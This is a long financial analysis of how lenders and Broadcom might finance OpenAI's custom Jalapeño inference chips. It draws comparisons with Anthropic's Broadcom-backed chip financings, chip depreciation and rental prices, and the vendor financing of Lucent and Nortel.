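OpenAI says it built Jalapeño for language models "across the industry", which refers to the models the chip can run, not to plans to sell it. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, called it "a very general purpose device", according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. But he told Axios that OpenAI needed so many of the chips that he couldn't imagine when it could sell them to anyone else. By late September the company had not ruled out a broader rollout, but expected to have its "hands full" for a long time, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* (2026).

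The tests support Ho's description. OpenAI had not designed the chip around any of the three models, and two of them came from other companies. Shan and colleagues say press coverage was wrong to describe Jalapeño as specialised for OpenAI's own models. Another user could therefore probably run useful models on it with the right software.

Software is a serious obstacle for other users. Each new family of models needs its own kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. OpenAI's engineers write them in Gluon, the company's own programming language, and some are about 3,000 lines long. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* calls the software's immaturity a weak point. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and would have to adapt their code.

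AI may be making this obstacle smaller. OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to get the three models running well within two months, though before these tests OpenAI had no kernels of its own for one of DeepSeek's main techniques. An outsider would probably take longer, without OpenAI's internal tools or the engineers who designed the chip. But a loan made now might not default until 2028 or later, and coding models will probably be much better by then.

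The hardware would be hard to sell in small lots because a buyer couldn't just put a few of the chips in its own servers. OpenAI installs Jalapeño in pairs of racks, one with 128 of the chips and the other with the ordinary processors that control them. Copper wiring joins the chips inside a rack, and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switches can link up to 2,048 chips across 16 such racks. A buyer would need the whole system and a building that could supply about 160 kilowatts to each pair of racks.

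The easiest solution would be for the second user to take over the racks where they stand. It would also need a deal with the building's owner, who might prefer to replace the racks with newer machines.

None of the accounts mentions the licence terms. The vehicle could probably sell racks it owned without a new licence to the chip's design, because under US law a patent holder's control over a product generally ends with an authorised sale. But the new user would need permission to use OpenAI's kernels and tools, or would have to write replacements. It would also need technical documents that OpenAI may regard as secret. Lenders could ask OpenAI to agree in advance to a licence that would pass to whoever took over the racks. Without one, they might have to negotiate with OpenAI's other creditors if OpenAI went bankrupt.

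Microsoft is the most obvious second user. It has access to OpenAI's chip work and runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, although in the spring it hesitated to buy 40% of the first chips. A new owner could also take over ChatGPT and keep running it on the same machines. The chips would then be almost as useful as before, but the new owner could press for a lower rent.

Any second user would have to be very large. At 160 kilowatts per pair, 1.3 gigawatts would power about 8,100 pairs of racks, or just over a million chips, though the real number may be lower because cooling also uses some of the electricity. Few companies could put that many unfamiliar chips to work, and those that could would know they had few rival bidders.

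### Compared with Google's and Nvidia's chips

The lenders in Broadcom's two deals for Anthropic have better security in this respect. Google designed Anthropic's chips, runs its own models on the same family and rents them to cloud customers. If Anthropic stopped paying, at least Google would already have the software and staff to use them.

| | Jalapeño | Google's TPUs | Nvidia's GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
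| Main users | OpenAI | Google, Anthropic and Google's cloud customers | Most AI companies and cloud companies |
| Work | Running models | Training and running models | Training and running models |
| Evidence of market value | None yet | Google's cloud prices | Several rental price indexes |

Google has also extended its chip partnership with Broadcom to 2031 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference*), so Google's chips will probably have engineers and software updates for years. Jalapeño's future, by contrast, depends on OpenAI, whose default the lenders are worried about.

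Google's chips are still much harder to resell than Nvidia's. If Anthropic gave up several gigawatts of chips at once, Google might be the only buyer able to take most of them, and it could offer a low price.

Nvidia's chips have many possible users. Indexes track the hourly rent for each model, so a lender can see its collateral losing value in time to react. Nobody has ever rented out a Jalapeño, OpenAI's custom chip, so an appraiser would have to estimate its value from the prices of other chips.

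### How fast AI chips lose value

A newer chip can make an old one uneconomic even if the old one still works. Many data centres have a fixed supply of electricity, so each old rack uses power that a better one could use. Shan and colleagues report that a Rubin system does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a GB200. An owner who replaced GB200s with Rubin systems could therefore sell more than five times as much computing from the same building. If the extra income exceeded the cost of the new racks, the owner would remove the old ones even if they were fully paid for.

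AI could also shorten the time between generations. OpenAI credits its own models with speeding up Jalapeño's design, and by August it had a second generation deep in development and a third taking shape. *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (ServeTheHome, 2026) gives better performance per watt as the goal of the second. OpenAI's lenders would be financing a chip that OpenAI is already trying to surpass.

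However, AI companies have often been unable to get enough new chips, so they have kept renting old ones. CoreWeave, a cloud company, has signed contracts into 2029 for A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The article attributes the demand for old chips to power shortages and to older buildings, where newer racks may not fit.

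Open-weight models may also extend the life of old chips, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*. These models complete a task for about a fifth of the price of comparable closed models, and customers who want cheap answers don't always need the newest hardware. Ornn sells data on computing prices, so it benefits from an active rental market, but its argument is reasonable and could apply to Jalapeño, which already runs open-weight models.

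Companies' accounts don't show what a lender could sell the chips for, because each company makes its own estimate of how long its chips will stay useful. Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. 정 (2026) recalls in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that Michael Burry, an investor who bets on falling share prices, has accused big technology companies of inflating their profits by choosing periods that are too long. A company that spread $60 billion of chips over six years would record a cost of $10 billion a year, compared with $20 billion a year over three years.

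Rents are better evidence. The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, has the longest useful record.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Silicon Data index |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Silicon Data index |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions |

*GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) gives the first two figures and also describes a 64% fall from $8 an hour. The index, which fell by only 23% in nine months, is probably a better guide than the highest prices sellers once asked. Rents were rising again by spring 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase and linked it to demand for Anthropic's models and for open-weight models.

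The measures are not exactly comparable. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, 29% above the transaction price. Still, the measures suggest that a four-year-old H100 rented for nearly as much in late 2026 as a two-year-old one had in 2024, contrary to fears of rapid obsolescence.

Older chips can lose value relative to newer ones even while their rents rise. The investor Tunguz noted in April 2026 that the newer B200 rented for $1.80 an hour more than the H200, up from $0.28 the previous November, and took this as a sign that older chips were losing value. In September the gap in Ornn's prices was $2.19, with the B200 at $6.75 and the H200 at $4.56. Scarcity was raising the price of all chips, but customers were paying a growing premium for the better ones. If the scarcity ended, prices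 for older chips would probably fall further than those for newer ones.

The rise in chip rents may already be ending. On 22 November, H100 rents were still up nearly 60% from a year earlier, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), although Nvidia's shares had lost almost half their value since October. Some analysis attributed the increase to tighter credit, since companies that can't borrow to buy new chips may have to rent old ones. A high rent therefore isn't always a sign of healthy demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* later described a sudden oversupply in recent weeks. Both reports can be right, since rents can be falling and still be well above last year's level.

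### What a second user would have to pay

Jalapeño's low price reduces what the chips would have to earn to repay the lenders. If the first phase costs $18 billion and contains about a million chips, each one costs around $17,000, including its share of the racks. To repay that over five years at 6.1%, the average rate in the June deal for Anthropic, each chip would have to earn about $0.47 an hour. At the June deal's price of $35 billion per gigawatt, it would have to earn about $1.19.

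By OpenAI's figures, one Jalapeño does 0.8 to 1.1 times as much inference at peak as one of the Blackwell chips in the tests. The B200, also a Blackwell chip, rented for $6.75 an hour in September. If a Jalapeño rented for a quarter of that, about $1.70 an hour, the income would repay the loan at either price and leave at least $0.50 an hour for the building, electricity and staff.

These sums are inferences, and they overstate Jalapeño's value in some ways. The B200's rent is for a chip that can also train models and that customers already know how to use and can rent in small numbers. A million Jalapeños coming onto the market together would push prices down, and they would earn nothing while the new user wrote software for them. Still, the comparison shows that the new user could get much less out of the chips than OpenAI and still pay enough rent, as long as computing remained scarce.

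### Two ways the value could fall

Suppose a vehicle buys $100 million of chips with about $85 million of senior debt, $13 million of junior debt and $2 million from the owner, the same proportions as in the June deal. It repays each loan in equal yearly payments over five years, at the June interest rates. The table compares chips that lose 15% of their remaining value each year with chips that lose 40%.

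| Years after delivery | Senior debt left | All debt left | Chips' value, losing 15% a year | Chips' value, losing 40% a year | Senior shortfall at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $69.8m | $80.7m | $85.0m | $60.0m | $9.8m |
| 2 | $53.8m | $62.2m | $72.3m | $36.0m | $17.8m |
| 3 | $36.9m | $42.7m | $61.4m | $21.6m | $15.3m |
| 4 | $19.0m | $22.0m | $52.2m | $13.0m | $6.0m |

If the chips lose 15% of their value a year, they stay worth more than the debt, and selling them at that value would repay all the lenders. If they lose 40% a year, the junior lenders lose everything in a default at any of these dates, and the senior lenders are only partly repaid. The senior lenders' shortfall is largest after two years, because the early payments reduce the debt more slowly than the chips lose value. On $50 billion of chips, that shortfall would be $8.9 billion, which Broadcom would have to pay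 if it had backed the senior debt.

The junior lenders on this loan are safe as long as the chips lose less than about 19% of their value each year, and the senior lenders are safe up to just under 27%. Between September 2024 and June 2025, H100 rents fell at an annual rate of about 29%. Rents later recovered, but too late to help a lender forced to sell in mid-2025.

For Jalapeño, the discount needed to attract a second user could matter as much as age. Suppose the chips lose 15% of their value a year, and after two years the best offer is half of what they would be worth to OpenAI. The sale would raise $36.1 million, almost the same as if the chips had lost 40% a year and sold without a discount. Even a 14% discount at that point would cause the junior lenders a loss.

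The size of the discount would depend heavily on why OpenAI had failed. If it had lost its customers to a rival, the rival would need more computing power and might accept an unfamiliar chip to get it quickly. If demand for AI had fallen across the industry, plenty of Nvidia chips would be available to rent cheaply, and few companies would have reason to learn to use Jalapeño.

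## Whether lenders will supply the money, and at what price

Nobody has publicly agreed to lend against OpenAI's chips, but less than three weeks after Broadcom's talks with OpenAI were first reported, lenders agreed to a second, larger financing for Anthropic's chips. On 26 October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone announced a $63 billion deal in which a new special-purpose vehicle will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. This deal is the closest guide to what OpenAI could expect. Its junior debt cost more than in the June financing, and about half of that debt probably had no committed buyer on the day of the announcement.

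### How the $63 billion deal came together

| Stage | Total | Senior debt | Junior debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks, 20 August | Over $60 billion, possibly $100 billion | $60–70 billion | About $30 billion |
| Marketing, from 5 October | $60 billion | $42 billion | $18 billion |
| Announcement, 26 October | $63 billion | About $43.5 billion | About $19.5 billion |

The August figures come from Bloomberg's sources, via The Standard, and the final senior figure comes from a Reuters report published by KSL. The final junior figure is the total minus the senior debt. Junior debt stayed at roughly 30% of the total throughout, so Broadcom changed the size of the deal much more than the split between senior and junior debt.

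Lenders may have refused to supply as much as $100 billion at once, or October's deal may be the first of the stages that TNW's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* mentioned in August. The final deal is for Anthropic alone, although on 2 October The American Bazaar's *Broadcom lines up $60 billion financing package to fund AI chips* (2026) still mentioned other companies.

On 5 October the three banks began offering parts of the senior loan to other banks. 李's *创纪录AI芯片融资启动分销* explains that the three banks were relying on Broadcom's A- credit rating, which could later allow them to move the debt into the investment-grade bond market. They planned to sell the junior debt later, perhaps only after Anthropic's stock market listing, because its buyers would depend on Anthropic and would want to see the company's accounts. Blackstone had already promised to take $9 billion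 of the $18 billion.

According to the Wall Street Journal, some banks considered leaving the negotiations, and Hock Tan agreed to higher interest rates. The total still rose by $3 billion between the start of marketing and the announcement, so any banks that did leave can't have reduced the available money much.

In the final deal, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior debt, which Broadcom backs. The joint statement calls Blackstone the "sole provider of the committed portion" of the junior debt. That wording implies that another portion had no committed lender. If Blackstone's share was still $9 billion, about $10.5 billion remained to be sold.

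Apollo, which led the June deal, isn't among the four firms, although in August it was in talks to take part. It may still buy some of the debt from the banks, or it may prefer to lend to other borrowers.

Tan said the deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth". It does show that four large firms were willing to take part. But banks that arrange a loan of this size usually mean to resell most of it, and if they can't, the unsold debt uses up money they could have lent to the next borrower, which might be OpenAI.

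### What the money cost

Blackstone's part of the junior debt pays 10% interest, compared with 8.5% on the junior debt in June, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 张 in *AI融资成本攀升*. On $9 billion, the extra 1.5 percentage points add $135 million in interest in the first full year. Blackstone also gets fees and buys the debt at a discount. If the discount matched the one to two cents on the dollar that The Paypers reported for June, and the vehicle repaid the debt in equal yearly instalments over five years, Blackstone would earn 10.4% to 10.8% a year, not counting fees.

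Companies with credit similar to Anthropic's were paying about 7% on public bonds at the time. 张 gives two reasons for the gap of more than three percentage points. Investors had grown wary of how much technology companies were borrowing in a short time, and the first big investor in a large deal usually gets paid extra to make sure the deal goes ahead.

The sale of the remaining junior debt should help show which reason matters more. 张 reports that other investors may get a lower rate than Blackstone. If they accept a rate near June's 8.5%, Blackstone's 10% was mostly a reward for going first. If they also want 10%, the price of lending to AI labs has risen, and OpenAI would probably have to pay at least that much.

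Blackstone also hoped to gain from a better credit rating for Anthropic. It had told its investment partners that Anthropic would probably receive an investment-grade rating after its listing, which would lower the company's borrowing costs. Debt that pays 10% becomes more valuable when similar debt pays less. If investors came to accept 7% on debt repaid in five equal yearly payments, each dollar of it would be worth about $1.08, a gain of roughly $0.7 billion on $9 billion.

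By 30 October, Blackstone had changed its forecast and was telling investors that Anthropic might be rated below investment grade, according to EconoTimes' *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating* (2026). A few days after the listing, fund managers still expected a rating of BB, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). Seyfferth's *Anthropic-Schulden* (2026) attributes that prediction to the Wall Street Journal.

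These are forecasts, and the largest rating agencies may disagree. But they came after Anthropic had published its accounts and raised a record sum, which suggests that neither was enough to persuade lenders. Radar Digital puts Anthropic's spending commitments at $900.9 billion through 2045. Only $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. So lenders are probably less worried about the coming year than about whether the business can pay for the rest. International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026) raises the same question.

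The interest rate on the senior debt hasn't been published. The 5.75% rate from June is the best guide, though Tan's reported concession suggests the new rate could be higher. The senior rate affects the overall cost more than the junior rate does, because there is more than twice as much senior debt.

Neither the banks nor Blackstone appears to have disclosed how the resale went in November and early December. This doesn't mean the resale failed, because the junior debt was to be sold over several months, and 张 expects it to begin trading among large institutions only after the vehicle draws the money in 2027.

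In August, Epoch AI argued that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing, and that later deals could become larger and cheaper if the first ones performed well. That forecast looks half right so far, since the October deal was almost twice the size of June's but its junior debt was more expensive. The October deal also had more than four times as much junior debt, which made it harder to sell, so the higher price doesn't prove that lenders trusted Anthropic less.

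### What limits the supply

US law generally stops a bank from lending more than 15% of its capital to a single borrower unless the loan is backed by extra collateral. Banks often set lower limits for themselves.

For the senior debt, the most important limit may be how much exposure to Broadcom lenders will accept. Semafor compared this kind of support to parents co-signing the lease on a first apartment. A bank that already holds senior debt from the Anthropic deals may hesitate to lend for OpenAI's chips, because doing so would increase its dependence on Broadcom even though a different company would use the chips. TNW reports that in August bond traders were already weighing about $70 billion of such promises of support by AI companies.

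For junior lenders, by contrast, OpenAI would be a new name, so a fund that already held as much Anthropic debt as its rules allowed could still lend to OpenAI. But the fund might also limit its total lending to AI companies, and a slump in demand for AI could hurt both labs at once.

Credit ratings further restrict the supply of junior money. Insurers and pension funds have a great deal of money to invest for long periods, but according to 第一财经's *AI巨头，或获垃圾级评级* (2026), many of them can't hold much debt from borrowers rated below investment grade.

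Suppose an insurer has $200 billion to invest, and its rules let it put 5% into debt below investment grade and 0.5% into any one such borrower. It could buy $10 billion of this debt in total, but only $1 billion from Anthropic. Selling the remaining $10.5 billion of junior debt would take at least 11 insurers of this size.

That is why bankers for both labs have been pressing the rating agencies. Rao (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, that they wanted investment-grade ratings quickly. Anthropic already had its BB+ from KBRA, but that rating is based on limited information and analysis. 许, in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, relays that KBRA saw figures for revenue and adjusted operating income but not free cash flow, and that it used a risk score instead of a full financial model. Ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch will count for more.

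Blackstone's total size is a poor guide to how much more it could lend, because much of its money is in property and company ownership, and each fund has its own rules. The $9 billion reportedly came from several Blackstone funds. In June, Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, said the firm was providing financing through its credit and insurance business, according to Apollo.

The same firms also keep appearing in deal after deal.

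| Firm | Anthropic, June | Anthropic, October | OpenAI talks | Other AI business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Led the lending | In talks in August, not a lead in October | Approached | Talks with Oracle |
| Blackstone | Lender | Committed junior lender | Approached | |
| Morgan Stanley | Arranger | Senior arranger | | Anthropic's listing |
| Citi | Arranged one slice | Senior arranger | | |
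| Goldman Sachs | | | | Talks with Oracle, Nvidia's financing coalition, Anthropic's listing |

Repeat lenders can assess a new deal faster, but each deal uses up part of what they can invest in AI chips. If a handful of firms turned cautious at the same time, they could hold up several projects.

Anthropic will probably need these lenders again before long. According to 张, the October money was to buy about 1.5 gigawatts of chips, while Broadcom plans to deliver 5 gigawatts to Anthropic in 2027. If the remaining 3.5 gigawatts also cost about $40 billion each, Anthropic would need another $140 billion. It could pay for some of the chips with money from its listing, and other companies may help, but OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic, Broadcom's largest customer, for money to buy Broadcom's products.

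### The other borrowers

In the week of the first reports about OpenAI, Oracle, the software and cloud-computing company, was negotiating with Apollo and Goldman Sachs to finance chips. Oracle also planned to use a separate leasing company, according to Scott, so it was seeking much the same kind of financing. Apollo was in both sets of talks and could compare the two borrowers directly.

SpaceX wanted $40 billion for Nvidia chips, $60 billion was on offer for Anthropic, and $30 billion to $50 billion was under discussion for OpenAI. Lenders therefore faced requests for **$130 billion to $150 billion in a single week**, not counting Oracle's.

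If Elon Musk is right that SpaceX's financing has already closed, lenders can still lend large sums quickly to a borrower they like. But SpaceX is a weak guide to OpenAI's chances, because it had already raised $86.2 billion from its listing, according to TNW, and was buying chips that many other companies could use.

Nvidia is trying to organise lending on an even larger scale. TNW reported in August that a coalition including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs was arranging more than $500 billion for the AI build-out. Much of that money could go to companies that buy Nvidia's chips instead of Broadcom's.

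The most recent estimate of this borrowing comes from a September report by BofA Securities, Bank of America's investment-banking arm. According to 金融界, AI companies, projects and asset-backed securities had issued $1.374 trillion of debt since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, including $635.1 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure was already 86% of the amount issued from November 2022 through the end of 2025. SpaceX's loan and the October deal for Anthropic would bring the total to nearly $1.48 trillion if both counted in full.

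A $50 billion loan for OpenAI would equal about 8% of the debt issued in 2026 up to the time of that report, and a $30 billion loan about 5%, so the market as a whole is clearly large enough. But most of that debt isn't junior debt that depends on a loss-making lab for repayment, and demand for government-backed or highly rated bonds is weak evidence of how many investors would buy the riskier kind.

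In August, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission agreed that rules requiring sellers of securitised debt to keep some of the risk don't apply to data-centre securitisations, TNW reported. Arrangers of those deals can therefore sell all of the debt and lend again sooner. It is uncertain whether the same reasoning would cover a vehicle that owns only chips.

### What would carry over to OpenAI

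Broadcom could reuse the basic structure almost unchanged. If it also backed OpenAI's senior debt, which no report confirms, banks could offer that debt to the same kinds of investors based on the same A- rating.

The biggest difference is that Anthropic listed in November. The listing gave junior lenders published accounts to study and raised a lot of cash, which protects anyone relying on Anthropic's rent. OpenAI doesn't plan to list before 2027, and junior lenders would also worry about its larger losses and its chips, which are harder to resell.

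The terms that bankers showed investors in October also gave Anthropic the option to pay Broadcom rent in notes instead of cash, according to 李. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares. If Anthropic can use them to pay the rent on these chips, Broadcom would presumably have to pass cash on to the vehicle, and the junior lenders would also be relying partly on Broadcom. No similar offer to OpenAI has been reported.

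All of this suggests a higher interest rate for OpenAI, but the rate alone probably wouldn't stop a deal. The table below shows hypothetical yearly payments on $50 billion over five years. The last three rows split the debt as in October, with 69% senior and 31% junior.

| Assumed rates | Average rate | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| June deal's average | 6.1% | $11.9 billion |
| Senior 5.75%, junior 10% | 7.1% | $12.2 billion |
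| Senior 5.75%, junior 12% | 7.7% | $12.4 billion |
| Senior 6.75%, junior 12% | 8.4% | $12.6 billion |

Even in the last row, OpenAI would pay about $12.6 billion a year, only 6% more than the $11.9 billion it would pay at June's rates. A company that can afford $11.9 billion can probably afford the extra $0.7 billion. Finding enough junior lenders at any reasonable rate would be harder. At October's split, Broadcom would need $9.3 billion of junior money for a $30 billion deal and $15.5 billion for a $50 billion deal, while some of Anthropic's $19.5 billion might still be for sale.

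Timing makes this harder. The banks expected to sell much of Anthropic's junior debt after its listing, when buyers could read the accounts. If OpenAI's lenders also wanted to wait for accounts, they would have to wait until well into 2027, when Broadcom is due to be delivering the first 1.3 gigawatts. A deal before the end of 2026 would therefore probably need a large investor to commit early, as Blackstone did for Anthropic, and that investor would expect to be paid well for it.

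Waiting might not help OpenAI. Anthropic's accounts reassured people about its growth but also drew attention to its $900.9 billion of commitments, and OpenAI's accounts could have a similar effect.

Broadcom could make the junior debt easier to sell by reducing the amount. With the same split between senior and junior debt as in June, a $50 billion deal would need only about $6.5 billion of junior debt, but senior lenders would have to take on as much debt that depends on Broadcom's credit as they had just accepted for Anthropic.

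## The dispute over a supplier financing its own customers

Broadcom can make OpenAI's debt easier to sell by backing more of it, but more of Broadcom's sales would then depend on a risk it had taken itself. This is the main objection to vendor financing, in which a seller lends to its customer or guarantees the customer's debt so that the customer can buy its products.

Campbell and Pau objected in June to Broadcom's first deal for Anthropic, calling it a risky move to boost demand for its chips. They wrote that Nvidia had used similar methods, but that Broadcom has less money to fall back on.

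The sales are real, because the special-purpose vehicle pays for the racks with lenders' money. But some of them might not have happened without Broadcom's guarantee, so they are weaker evidence of demand than sales to a customer that pays with its own money. If the customer fails, Broadcom loses that customer's future orders and also has to repay the vehicle's lenders.

Losing Anthropic's orders could cost Broadcom more than the guarantee. Anthropic is likely to bring in about a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027, according to trend.at's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chips* (2026). Broadcom forecasts about $115 billion in AI revenue for fiscal 2027, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, so Anthropic's share would be about $38 billion. At the chip division's recent operating margin of 61%, Broadcom would lose up to $23 billion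 of profit a year, compared with a single $14 billion payment in the earlier example of a default.

It is unclear how many of the sales depend on Broadcom's promise. In June, lenders supplied only 13% of the debt without it. Semafor reported that some lenders turned down the unbacked notes because they hadn't seen Anthropic's finances in detail. By October the unbacked share had risen to 31%, which suggests that Anthropic needed Broadcom's help less, although about half of that debt probably had no committed buyer yet.

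### Arranging, guaranteeing and lending

A supplier can help a customer borrow in three ways. If a lab stops paying when it owes $10 billion, and the chips securing the debt sell for $6 billion, $4 billion of the debt remains unpaid.

| What the supplier does | Who provides the cash | Supplier's loss on the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Arranges a loan from others | Outside lenders | None |
| Guarantees the loan | Outside lenders | $4 billion |
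| Lends the money itself | The supplier | $4 billion, or up to $10 billion if it has no claim on the chips |

A guarantee can therefore cost as much as a loan secured on the same chips. Its main advantage is that the supplier keeps its cash unless the customer defaults. Broadcom has done, or agreed to do, all three for Anthropic.

### The loan of up to $42 billion

Broadcom agreed to lend directly to Anthropic more than two months before the June deal. The contract took effect on 31 March 2026, and Anthropic disclosed it about six months later in the prospectus for its public share offering.

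Anthropic can use the loan only to pay the quarterly equipment fees that one of its subsidiaries owes Broadcom, and the contract rules out any payment in cash, Rijo reports. In effect, Broadcom accepts a promise to pay later instead of the rent. According to KSL, the loan could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year lease of Google's TPUs. That is about 20 months of rent at the average rate, and Anthropic would have to find the other $83 billion itself.

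The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Each quarter's interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, so $1 billion of rent paid in notes would grow to $1.56 billion after five years at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion in equal quarterly amounts over five years, it would owe about $52 billion at the end at 9%, assuming that the limit excludes interest and that none of the notes has been repaid or turned into shares.

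A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. For example, a lender with a $100 note and a conversion price of $50 can swap it for two shares. If the shares trade at $80, the lender can convert the note into $160 of stock. If they trade at $30, the lender does better to keep the note and collect $100 plus interest. Amazon lent Anthropic $8 billion through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and the notes are now converting into non-voting preferred stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

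If Broadcom's notes convert, Anthropic will have paid for part of its computing with its own shares. Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the contracts it filed, so outsiders may be unable to work out how many shares Broadcom could receive.

The interest rate suggests Broadcom isn't lending cheaply to win the business. Companies with credit like Anthropic's were paying about 7% on public bonds in October, and convertible notes usually pay less than ordinary debt because the lender can profit from a rise in the shares. Broadcom gets 9% and the chance to convert. But it has to wait for its money, while bondholders receive their interest in cash.

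Broadcom has some protection. In April, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more. Broadcom can also name another firm to provide the financing. If Anthropic defaults in certain ways, much of its remaining rent could fall due at once, just when it might be unable to use the notes to pay.

### The conflict of interest

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financing partner create "potential conflicts of interest", which could affect Anthropic's access to computing power. It also said Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware could leave Anthropic without enough equipment.

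Broadcom helps set the price of the equipment, collects the rent, lends Anthropic money for the rent and could become a shareholder. It gains as a supplier when Anthropic orders more, but as a lender it might prefer Anthropic to order less and save its cash. If the two disagreed over the price of the next racks, Anthropic would be bargaining with a company it might already owe billions.

Like Broadcom, Google has more than one interest in these deals. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Google sells the chips in the June deal and also owns part of Anthropic.

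### How the loan relates to the $63 billion financing

The loan is easy to confuse with the senior debt in the October financing, because banks first marketed that debt at $42 billion too. Broadcom would fund the convertible notes itself unless it named another firm to do so. Outside lenders are providing the senior debt, which Broadcom guarantees.

The loan and the October financing probably concern some of the same equipment, though the published documents don't confirm this. Broadcom said the $63 billion was for part of a computing agreement it had already announced, with deliveries from 2027. Anthropic's April agreement with Broadcom and Google also provides TPUs from 2027. The terms bankers showed investors in October included the option to pay Broadcom in notes.

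In its announcement, Broadcom describes the vehicle as leasing the chips to Anthropic, but the notes pay rent that Anthropic owes to Broadcom. Perhaps the vehicle leases the chips to Broadcom, which then leases them to Anthropic, but this is a guess.

The $125.2 billion lease is also larger than needed to repay the October financing. If the senior debt costs 5.75% and the junior debt 10%, repaying $63 billion over five years would take about $77 billion. The other $48 billion could be rent on more chips or could cover other costs and profit.

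If Anthropic does use notes to pay rent on the chips in the October deal, Broadcom's risk will stay about the same or even grow with each payment, whereas under an ordinary lease it would fall. For example, if $1 billion of rent were due, Anthropic would give Broadcom a note, and Broadcom would pay the vehicle $1 billion in cash, which the vehicle would use to pay its lenders. Broadcom would then have less debt to guarantee, but Anthropic would owe it $1 billion more. Because the notes and the guarantee wouldn't both be at their maximum at the same time, adding the two limits would overstate what Broadcom could lose.

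### Whether OpenAI might get a similar loan

No account of the October talks with OpenAI mentions a direct loan or convertible notes. The closest arrangement is the stalled spring plan for Broadcom to finance OpenAI's first chips itself.

Amie Thuener told analysts in September that Broadcom would rather not lend directly, but its loan agreement with Anthropic had by then been in effect for more than five months. Her statement doesn't strictly contradict the agreement, since Anthropic didn't expect to issue any notes before its stock market listing and Broadcom can bring in another firm to fund them. Still, the agreement shows that Broadcom will commit to lending directly when a customer matters enough.

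Competition could push Broadcom further into financing OpenAI. trend.at cites media reports that Nvidia, which already owns part of OpenAI, was negotiating a $250 billion guarantee for it. That is about seven times what Broadcom would guarantee on a $50 billion loan under October's split. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was committing "a massive amount of its balance sheet" and that Broadcom was having to follow. If he is right, OpenAI can cite Nvidia's terms when asking Broadcom for better ones.

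### Lucent and Nortel

The telecom equipment makers Lucent and Nortel competed in a similar way in the late 1990s, lending young phone and internet companies money to buy their equipment. When investors stopped funding these companies around 2000, many went bankrupt, and the suppliers lost their loans and their customers.

| Supplier | Support promised to customers | Supplier's yearly revenue | Support as a share of revenue |
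|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, 2000 | About $8 billion | About $34 billion | 24% |
| Nortel, around 2000 | About $3 billion | About $30 billion | 10% |
| Broadcom, loan to Anthropic only | $42 billion | About $106 billion | 40% |
| Broadcom, loan and both guarantees | Up to $114.5 billion | About $106 billion | 108% |

By this measure, Broadcom has gone much further than Lucent or Nortel did. The last row is the least comparable, because those companies mostly promised loans, while Broadcom would pay on its guarantees only after a default and the sale of the chips. It is also accurate only if the loan and the guarantees don't overlap. Broadcom's revenue is growing quickly, so the percentages should fall if the company makes no new promises.

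For Lucent, the lost sales mattered more than the bad loans. Its annual revenue, excluding the businesses it had spun off, fell by roughly $16 billion between fiscal 2000 and 2002, about twice the total it had promised to lend. Nortel's revenue also fell by more than half, but the company survived until 2009, so its customer loans can't be the main reason it failed.

Lucent's dealings with its customer Winstar show how a lender's conflict of interest can work. Lucent had agreed to lend Winstar up to $2 billion, and it pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before it was needed, which helped Lucent meet its sales targets. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001. In *Winstar Communications* (2009), a US appeals court upheld an order for Lucent to give back $188 million that Winstar had repaid a few months before the bankruptcy. The court found that Lucent had enough influence over Winstar to count legally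 as an insider. Nobody has accused Broadcom of anything similar, but a supplier that finances its customers has the same incentive to push them to buy early.

The comparison is weaker for the customers. Winstar's credit line was more than twice its yearly revenue, while Anthropic's $42 billion loan is about 60% of its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI is closer to the telecom cases because a $50 billion financing would equal a year of its revenue at the November rate, and it is still losing a lot of money.

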